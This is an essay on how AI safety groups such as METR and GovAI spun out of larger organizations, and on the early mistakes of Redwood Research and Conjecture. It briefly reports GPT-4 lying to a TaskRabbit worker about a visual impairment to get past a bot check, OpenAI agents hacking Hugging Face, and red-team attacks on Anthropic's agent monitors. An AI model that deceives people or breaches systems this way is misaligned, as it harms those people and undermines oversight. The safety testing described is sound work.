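In the summer of 2022, Beth Barnes left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit, where she worked on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. This work grew into a project called ARC Evals, which mainly tested whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and make more copies of itself. ARC Evals had a small team of employees and contractors, was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

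In September 2023 the project announced that it would leave ARC, and 11 weeks later it became METR. METR's *Updates* calls this the end of an incubation period. The two groups had little reason to stay together, because ARC's theorists needed few people, while the testers needed engineers, contractors and agreements with AI companies.

METR kept its leader, its methods and its contacts at those companies. It was also well known for one of the team's tests, described in TIME's profile *Beth Barnes*, in which GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to get past a check meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a visual impairment. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, served on METR's board and advised its researchers, but he is no longer affiliated, according to METR's page *Paul Christiano*.

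Less than five months after the separation, Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. In mid-2024 Barnes said policy was about 10% of METR's work and mostly one person's job, which suggests a staff of ten or somewhat more. That October, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, METR's first large institutional funding. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. It now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team.

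### GovAI and Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because of a university rule. In 2021, GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford wouldn't let him hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as a research center there depended on his appointment. The group had already thought about setting up a nonprofit, which would have much less administration. Most of its members also worked at other institutions.

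When it relaunched, GovAI initially kept its mission, its fellowship program and most of its research, and it shared a building with its former parent. Besides Dafoe, it had an acting director and eight other core staff, with one more about to join. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided temporary fiscal sponsorship. According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022, about a year after independence, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $770,000 from two other funders, though some of that may date from its time at Oxford.

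GovAI's move out of the Future of Humanity Institute mattered more than the announcement suggested. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. If GovAI had stayed, it would have struggled to grow and would eventually have had to leave anyway.

### From OpenAI to ARC

METR's parent, ARC, itself came out of an AI company. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team until he left in 2021 to concentrate on alignment theory. He founded ARC that April and was at first its only researcher. He brought his ideas and a strong record but left the models, code and team at OpenAI. Barnes joined a little over a year later and added a second line of work, which soon outgrew the first. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, one-fifth the size of METR's technical staff.

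Most other people who left AI companies also left without a team. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence and Goodfire each had only one founder from an AI company. Rishub Jain's nonprofit, which has several former Google researchers, is closer to a full spin-out. A researcher who leaves without a team can offer funders technical judgment and an impressive record, but still has to find out whether they work well with their new co-founders.

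### Terms of separation

A nonprofit may help a project it incubated to spin out, but an AI company has no particular reason to help a departing team. Either way, the founders have to settle six things.

| Matter | What to settle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | The employer usually owns code, data and unpublished results, so the team needs a transfer or license | METR continued the line of testing it had begun at ARC |
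| Staff | Who leaves, when, and who sponsors their visas | A METR hiring form still cited ARC's nonprofit status as a way around the visa lottery |
| Name | Whether the team can keep it | ARC Evals became METR; GovAI kept its name |
| Money | Which unspent grants move, and whether funders agree | GovAI used a temporary sponsor |
| Confidentiality | What founders can say about the parent | Barnes had signed a secret agreement with OpenAI |
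| Conflicts of interest | Board seats, shares and second jobs | GovAI published a policy |

Founders who leave an AI company in California can generally start a rival, because the state doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, but they still can't take trade secrets. British courts do enforce these agreements if they are reasonable, so a team in London may have to wait before starting a rival.

Confidentiality is a particular problem for a group that intends to judge its founders' former employer. In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes said that when she left OpenAI, she promised not to disparage the company or reveal the promise. She understood that she could still make true and reasonable statements, but this understanding came mainly from the OpenAI employee handling her departure. She sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023, after pledging to donate 80%, and only later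 learned or remembered that the company might have been able to cancel them.

Barnes thought the non-disparagement promise made little practical difference, because ordinary nondisclosure agreements already covered most of what she knew. METR also needed AI companies' permission to publish research related to its early work for them. A founder who has made no non-disparagement promise can therefore still be unable to report a danger. Barnes told Filan that nobody should treat METR as a watchdog until evaluators had guaranteed access and the right to disclose something about their results.

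Leaders with a second job create a different conflict of interest. GovAI first planned for Dafoe to co-lead it while working at DeepMind. A reader objected that GovAI's research on regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of that decision. By the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role that included some research. That was a better arrangement, because a leader can easily stay out of one hiring decision but not out of setting the whole research agenda.

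One of ARC Evals' advisers, Holden Karnofsky, had a conflict of interest. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funded ARC, and is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the team was testing. METR now has stricter funding rules and refuses donations from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, so it isn't completely independent of them.

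### Do spin-outs do better than other new organizations?

Spin-out companies generally do better than start-ups whose founders have no experience in the industry. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2007), Steven Klepper traced the origins of 725 American car makers and found that former employees of other car makers had founded 145 of them. These firms tended to outlast those whose founders had no relevant experience, and those from leading car makers did especially well.

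In *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance*, Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion about disk drive makers. The more capable a parent company was when its employees left, the more capable their new firm was and the more likely it was to survive.

Klepper argued that employees often leave because their managers don't see the value of an idea. Hobbhahn's exception for people whose agenda had outgrown their employer rests on the same reasoning.

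If spin-outs succeed more often than other new organizations, it may be because their founders were more capable to begin with. Strong organizations hire strong people, and the most capable teams may be the readiest to leave. Suppose strong teams succeed 60% of the time and others 20%, wherever they come from. If half of spin-outs have strong teams, compared with a fifth of other new organizations, then 40% of spin-outs will succeed and only 28% of the others, even though working for the parent organization contributed nothing to the difference.

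Researchers could reduce this problem by studying teams that had to leave for reasons unrelated to their quality. GovAI is close to such a case, because an employment rule prompted its separation, and it later attracted staff and grants. One case is weak evidence, and GovAI's funders already knew the team, but it suggests that a group can do well as a spin-out without having been unusually eager to leave.

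Survival is also a less useful measure for a nonprofit than for a car maker, since funders may keep supporting a familiar team after its research has stopped being useful. A spin-out can inherit its parent's blind spots along with its knowledge. If the field wants approaches that existing groups have overlooked, a mathematician from outside the field, like Daniel Murfet when he helped start Timaeus, may contribute more than another team from the same few employers.

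### What the parent and the field lose

An organization loses more when employees leave to start a new one than when they join an established competitor. In *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (2012), Benjamin Campbell and colleagues found this pattern among American law firms, even after allowing for how good the departing employees were. High earners were less likely than others to leave, but those who did were more likely than other leavers to found a new firm.

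Lawyers who leave to found a new firm can take clients with them, but ARC's theorists didn't depend on the testing team for income or results. An organization loses more when the people leaving supervise juniors who stay behind.

Running METR and ARC as separate organizations adds fairly little cost. METR lists seven operations staff for 25 technical staff, or 0.28 per technical employee. At that ratio, ARC's five researchers would need 1.4 operations staff, but ARC lists three. Separation therefore adds perhaps 1.6 jobs, which would cost about $190,000 a year at the salary in the illustrative first-year budget. The cost may be lower, because one person appears on both lists.

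Security is harder to share. METR reported two notable incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A team inside a large AI company has specialists to handle such attacks, but a spin-out that wants confidential information from several companies has to hire its own.

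A successful spin-out also keeps recruiting from the field long after it has left its parent. Ajeya Cotra, who used to head Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program, now works on risk assessment at METR (METR, *Ajeya Cotra*). She may well do more good there, but Coefficient was already short of grantmakers.

### Should more AI company staff leave?

Coefficient Giving argued in September 2026 that many people, especially at leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. It didn't explain why, but METR's recent work offers some support. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified to the US Senate about an incident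 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an OpenAI employee would have found it much harder to testify candidly about that.

Another argument for leaving is that AI companies can often replace a good researcher, because they can offer high salaries and the newest models. If the replacement is nearly as good, the company's safety work suffers little and the field gains a founder.

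Access to new models is the main argument for staying at an AI company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't finish large tests before the company releases the model. METR spent years building a reputation before its staff got into Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who resigned last month doesn't have that reputation. Leaving also means giving up the chance to object before the company makes a decision, and the researcher's replacement may be equally skilled but less willing to object.

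Some people who leave will want to build advanced AI. Anthropic's founders had a strong interest in safety when they left OpenAI with a team, and their company is now one of the largest developers of advanced AI. Whether that has made the world safer is one of the most disputed questions in the field. Coefficient can avoid funding another developer by looking at what the founders plan to build, but it has less control once a company raises money from investors.

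Coefficient's claim is most convincing for staff who can do their research with ordinary access to models or who have findings the public needs to hear, and least convincing for those who study how to change the training of unreleased models. The evidence on spin-outs also suggests recruiting colleagues who already work well together as a group, rather than one at a time, but their employer would then lose most of a safety team at once.

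## Early mistakes and what they cost

Even a team with money and good connections can spend its first two years badly. Redwood Research and Conjecture are the best-documented cases, because their leaders have publicly described their early mistakes and a group of anonymous critics wrote long assessments of both in 2023. Each had raised about $10 million or more before it had an agenda that clearly worked.

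### Redwood's first two years

Redwood began its safety research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall a plan to double the technical staff every six months. That would have meant sixteenfold growth in two years, faster than the tenfold growth Hobbhahn wanted for the whole field. Money was plentiful, talented people were arriving, and the founders expected to be unusually good at managing many researchers. By mid-2022 they had about 20 people, including interns.

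Redwood's first project used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and then training it on them. The team wanted a language model that could continue snippets of fan fiction without ever describing an injury, as practice for preventing much worse behavior. The method helped somewhat, but the model still failed on randomly chosen prompts. Redwood's first announcement made the result sound better than it was, and it published a correction after readers complained. Shlegeris blames the overstatement on the pressure he felt to look strong and competent while competing with Anthropic for hires.

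A major conference accepted the paper, but Shlegeris thinks it had little influence. He wishes Redwood had assumed its first project would go badly and chosen one that took a month, so that it could learn from the failure without losing much time.

Instead, Redwood expanded by adding interpretability as a second agenda, after its leaders decided in late 2021 that the project had gone well. Shlegeris considers that judgment premature. He chose interpretability partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but that turned out not to be the skill the work most needed.

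Around December 2022, Redwood was running REMIX, a program that brought in 30 to 50 junior people for interpretability projects. During a week's break, Shlegeris questioned whether this kind of research made sense. Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a model does, and explanations researchers had proposed over the years scored poorly. Greenblatt, who had joined a year earlier, says they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX started.

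People left as the two agendas faded, some by choice and some because the leaders wanted them to. By late 2023 four full-time staff remained. They wrote Redwood's first paper on AI control in about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it, and control became the agenda Redwood is known for. A follow-up paper, with more people coming and going, took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris attributes the delay to divided attention, inexperienced researchers and a poor test environment. Two projects are weak evidence about the best team size, but a shortage of staff evidently hadn't held Redwood back.

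### The 2023 critique and the replies

*Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, an anonymous series, began in March 2023 with a critique of Redwood. Its authors included two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, who thought signing it would be professionally unwise. They showed Redwood a draft before publishing.

The critics' main complaint was that Redwood had produced too little for its money. It had received just over $21 million, a third of it to run the Constellation office, and conferences had accepted two of its papers. The critics liked one of the papers but thought that pairs of doctoral students and independent researchers had done equally good work elsewhere, though they admitted to picking the best examples. By their figures, Redwood had about 3.5 times the annual funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI but a similar number of people working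 on alignment.

The critics blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and its leaders had let some of the more experienced staff go. The critics argued that senior researchers would have known that hundreds of people had spent almost a decade failing to solve similar problems. They might also have prevented two changes of agenda that each led to several people losing their jobs.

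After talking to current and former staff, the critics also reported burnout, work trials of up to four months, and dismissals with little warning, some after a personal crisis had made the person less productive. They gave few details, to protect their sources. Redwood privately disputed their claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture. One commenter said they had learned from an automated email that their short contract was over, but after talking to Shlegeris they attributed this to a communication problem.

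Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, conceded that growing too quickly was its most important error so far, and said it had strained inexperienced managers and given some staff an unexpectedly bad time. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times, but he went ahead because he worried that waiting for a clear agenda would slow the team's learning. He denied that the team had failed to understand earlier research, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting.

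Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood and later co-founded Transluce, defended Redwood's choice of problem but criticized the execution. He argued that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful ones. But after the first paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem, which he thought it should have been able to judge within one or two months. It also once lost a few weeks to what was essentially a known difficulty. He partly agreed that Redwood needed to know the field better, but mainly so that it could drop bad approaches sooner.

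Redwood had tried to recruit two more established researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah. Shlegeris believes that having a larger staff would have worked much better with either of them there. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez was also less experienced then.

Hobbhahn called Redwood a mostly successful experiment. He wrote in September 2023 that at worst it had produced a lot of talented safety researchers, and at best its research was valuable as well. An employee of ARC Evals, now METR, who was friendly with Redwood's staff, offered some support for the first claim, saying that Redwood's training programs and applicants had been ARC Evals' largest source of hires, providing three employees and two people on trial. Shlegeris is more critical of the research than Hobbhahn was, and now thinks Redwood basically shouldn't have done interpretability.

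Redwood hired too fast, according to the critics, the chief executive and the later podcast. The value of its early research is harder to judge. Redwood found that popular explanations of neural networks were worse than they looked, which was useful even if it disappointed the people who had hoped to improve them.

### Conjecture after eight months

Conjecture, a London company, started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. That November, it concluded that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment (Conjecture, 2022).

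Conjecture's interpretability team spent too long polishing a paper on a new way to divide up a neural network's internals, which had negligible practical use at the time. Months of work on how to think about language models led mainly to one post, which was popular but didn't help experienced researchers. Conjecture's incubator, Refine, didn't produce the radically different research agendas its organizers wanted.

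Conjecture's senior staff also spent much longer than expected seeking money from the usual alignment funders, and for a few months its researchers put too much effort into making their work easy for funders to follow. Conjecture decided that it had overestimated how much this would help and should have turned to products and venture capital sooner.

Conjecture then narrowed its research to one agenda, ran shorter experiments and resolved to publish rougher results. Its interpretability team reported learning more in the latest two months than in the first six. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted the assessment, *Conjecture*, on a research forum, where a reader, Ben Pace, thanked them for distinguishing work they liked from progress on alignment.

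Eight months is a short time to make progress on such a hard problem, so Conjecture applied a very strict standard. Its account of how it spent the time is more useful to other founders than its overall verdict.

The anonymous critics assessed Conjecture in June 2023, when it had at least 22 staff and had raised about $10 million, mostly from investors. They considered most of its research low quality, with confident claims that rested on little evidence. Startups are usually advised to stay small until they know customers want their product, and the critics thought this advice mattered even more in alignment, where it is harder to tell whether an idea is working. They also saw no clear plan for reconciling safety with investors' need for profit. They generally recommended working elsewhere and opposed further funding until Conjecture had dealt with their main concerns.

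They also questioned whether Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was trustworthy, alleging that he and the company had misrepresented themselves to funders and officials. Readers could not check this because the sources had asked for confidentiality.

Conjecture's leaders called the post a hit piece. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so. But they accused the critics of using outdated private discussions, ignoring the company's current direction and giving Leahy no credit. They also suspected that a disagreement about strategy had motivated the attack on their reputation, because Conjecture had criticized people in the field for supporting companies building superintelligence. The critics replied that over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone and removed two details,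 but kept their main claims and turned down a public debate for lack of time.

Conjecture thought it had put too much work into presentation, while its critics found many of its posts hard to understand. Both may be right, since a well-presented paper can still leave readers unsure what evidence would prove it wrong.

One reader thought it unfair to judge Conjecture by its early output, because a group that takes long shots usually has little to show until one succeeds. Another asked how funders should choose when anyone can claim to be taking long shots. The critics thought $10 million and 20 people was a lot to commit on speculation alone. Founders can avoid some of this argument by agreeing with their funders in advance on what would show that a long shot isn't working.

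The critics' anonymity caused a separate dispute. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* defended the right to face one's accuser and warned that anonymous calls to stop an organization's hiring and funding are easy to abuse. The critics posted under the name Omega. A commenter who replied to them in *Omega's Shortform* strongly disagreed with both critiques but wanted more people to scrutinize organizations, especially after FTX. Anonymity is a serious problem for the charges about dismissals and honesty, but less so for those about research and growth, which readers can compare with published papers and the organizations' own accounts.

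### Seven mistakes and their early signs

The table sorts the mistakes by how they do damage. The early signs are inferences from these cases, and nobody has tested how well they predict trouble.

| Mistake | Case | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring before testing the agenda | Redwood's plan to double every six months | Founders invent projects to keep new staff busy |
| Junior staff without supervision | REMIX projects that, according to the critics, failed for lack of mentoring | Researchers wait days for anyone to look at a result |
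| Founders do research while nobody manages | Redwood, often a "low-management environment" according to the ARC Evals employee | Staff can't say how well they are doing |
| Vague agreements between co-founders | Rarely public | Founders give staff different answers about the plan |
| One funder and a short runway | Redwood's reliance on Open Philanthropy; Timaeus's slow fundraising in 2024 | The next application decides the next experiment |
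| A weak board | Founders' control of Conjecture | No director has ever opposed a plan |
| Keeping results private too long | Redwood's unpublished interpretability work | A paper has been nearly ready for months |

Redwood's leaders were learning to manage while also learning to do this kind of research. The ARC Evals employee recommended coaching for Shlegeris if he kept managing people, specific praise for staff at least once a week, and time set aside to help the best performers develop. Coaching and having fewer people to manage would both have helped. By early 2023, the critics had heard that Redwood was changing who managed the research team and planned to give people two months' notice or feedback before letting them go.

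Co-founders who fall out have little reason to publish an account of it, so it is hard to document what happens when founders don't agree on terms early. Redwood came close to a related problem after the control paper, when its leaders seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies to put their ideas into practice. Staff who asked about job security were told they had none, and this honest answer made Redwood less attractive to work for. The same uncertainty would be worse between two founders who had never discussed what would make them stop, who would have the final say, or who would keep the name and code if one of them left.

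Open Philanthropy had provided $20 million of Redwood's $21.3 million in funding, or 94%. The FTX Future Fund had promised another $6.6 million that never arrived. Dependence on one funder can affect decisions even when money is plentiful. In 2025 Shlegeris was still nervous about spending $1 million on a dataset, even if it might be worth ten times that to the funder. He thought a staff member might halve the price with two weeks of work, which would be an excellent use of the time, but Greenblatt was tempted to pay more and get results sooner.

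**Boards.** According to the critics, one Redwood director was a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and another was married to one of its grantmakers. They worried that such ties made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge Redwood impartially. A reader replied that funders often take board seats and that this is generally considered responsible. Thomas did get good advice about growth through his closeness to the funder, but he didn't follow it. The critics also understood that Conjecture's founders controlled most of the votes, and suggested that control pass to an outside board once the company reached a certain size.

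**Publication.** Greenblatt studied how small language models decide whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He found many small rules and corrections that he couldn't summarize simply, and most of this work was never published. Publishing it might have warned researchers who expected neat explanations. The critics estimated that writing up results takes 10–20% of a project's time, or about three to five weeks for a six-month project. They thought Redwood chose not to publish some work because much of its research was meant to guide its own plans, and because some of its leaders worried about adding weak papers to the field. Even with these concerns, a short, cautious write-up would have been better than none.

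### Does failure cost little?

Cotra warned in 2023 that seed grants to inexperienced founders often led to complications. She didn't list them, but the cases of Redwood and Conjecture suggest some. A professor's university already has payroll, a complaints procedure and rules about dismissal, while new founders have to create these as they learn to manage. A funder that loses faith in an academic project can let the grant end, but doing the same to a new organization may put its whole staff out of work. Job applicants may also take a large grant as a sign that somebody has checked how the organization is run.

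Redwood's history partly supports Hobbhahn's view that failure does little harm because the staff keep their new skills. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of the roughly 40 people who attended its first bootcamp now work on AI safety, although many would have done so anyway. But the critics knew at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity. People who burn out may also leave the field, taking their skills with them.

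The cost of a mistake depends heavily on how big the organization is when its founders discover it. A team of six that takes a year to find out its agenda doesn't work has spent six person-years, or $1.2 million at $200,000 per person. If the team instead doubles every six months and takes two years to find out, it has spent 45 person-years, or $9 million. Hobbhahn's view therefore fits small groups that fail quickly, but Cotra's caution is a better fit for large ones that find out late.

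### Remedies that conflict

Thomas had a reasonable argument for hiring early. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a year spent with just six people is a large part of the time left.

In an invented example, two teams start with six people each. One doubles every six months from the start, while the other stays at six for a year before it starts doubling. The cautious team isn't busy hiring, so it learns after six months whether its agenda works, while the growing team needs a year. If the agenda fails, each team switches to one that works, but the growing team first shrinks to four people, as Redwood did. The table shows how many useful person-years each team completes in two years.

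| Plan | First agenda works | First agenda fails |
|---|---|---|
| Double every six months from the start | 45 | 4 |
| Stay at six for a year, then double every six months | 24 | 21 |

In this example, hiring before testing the first agenda is better on average if the agenda has more than about a 45% chance of working. If only one year is left, the threshold rises to 50%, because new staff have less time to be useful. A short deadline is therefore a poor reason by itself to hire early. The example leaves out the time it takes to train newcomers, and including it would favor waiting.

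Other remedies conflict too. Senior researchers can recognize a dead end, but they can also talk a team out of something new. Steinhardt thought a randomly chosen machine learning researcher would have called Redwood's first problem infeasible, but he wouldn't have dropped it for that reason. Asking such a researcher how to tell within a month that an approach is failing may be more useful. Long work trials reduce the risk of a bad hire but leave people anxious about their jobs. Publishing quickly brings criticism while mistakes are still easy to fix, but the critics thought Conjecture's standard for publication was already too low.

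Founders can also overcorrect for early mistakes. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood now does too much research that seems likely to work and too little that would matter enormously if it succeeded.

### A first-year checklist

1. **Before the first hire:** Write down who has the final say, what happens if a founder leaves, and what would make the founders close the organization. Redwood's staff had to ask whether it would continue.
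2. **Month one:** Finish a small project and share the result, even if it is disappointing. Shlegeris wishes Redwood had started this way.
3. **Before each larger project:** Agree on a date and a result that would make the team stop. Steinhardt thought Redwood could have saved months by giving up sooner.
4. **Before expanding:** Get a result that an outside expert finds convincing, and make sure someone has time to supervise each new person. Redwood brought in junior researchers for an agenda its leaders already doubted.
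5. **Every week:** Make sure each employee gets feedback from a named manager. Give people on trial a fixed end date.
6. **When budgeting:** Count only money that has arrived, and limit how long researchers spend on fundraising. Redwood never received its FTX grant, and Conjecture lost months trying to impress funders.
7. **By month six:** Ask a director who doesn't depend on the founders or the main funder to argue against the hiring plan. Thomas heard several warnings, but nobody stopped him.
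8. **By month eight:** Publish an account of what didn't work, as Conjecture did, while there is still money to change course.
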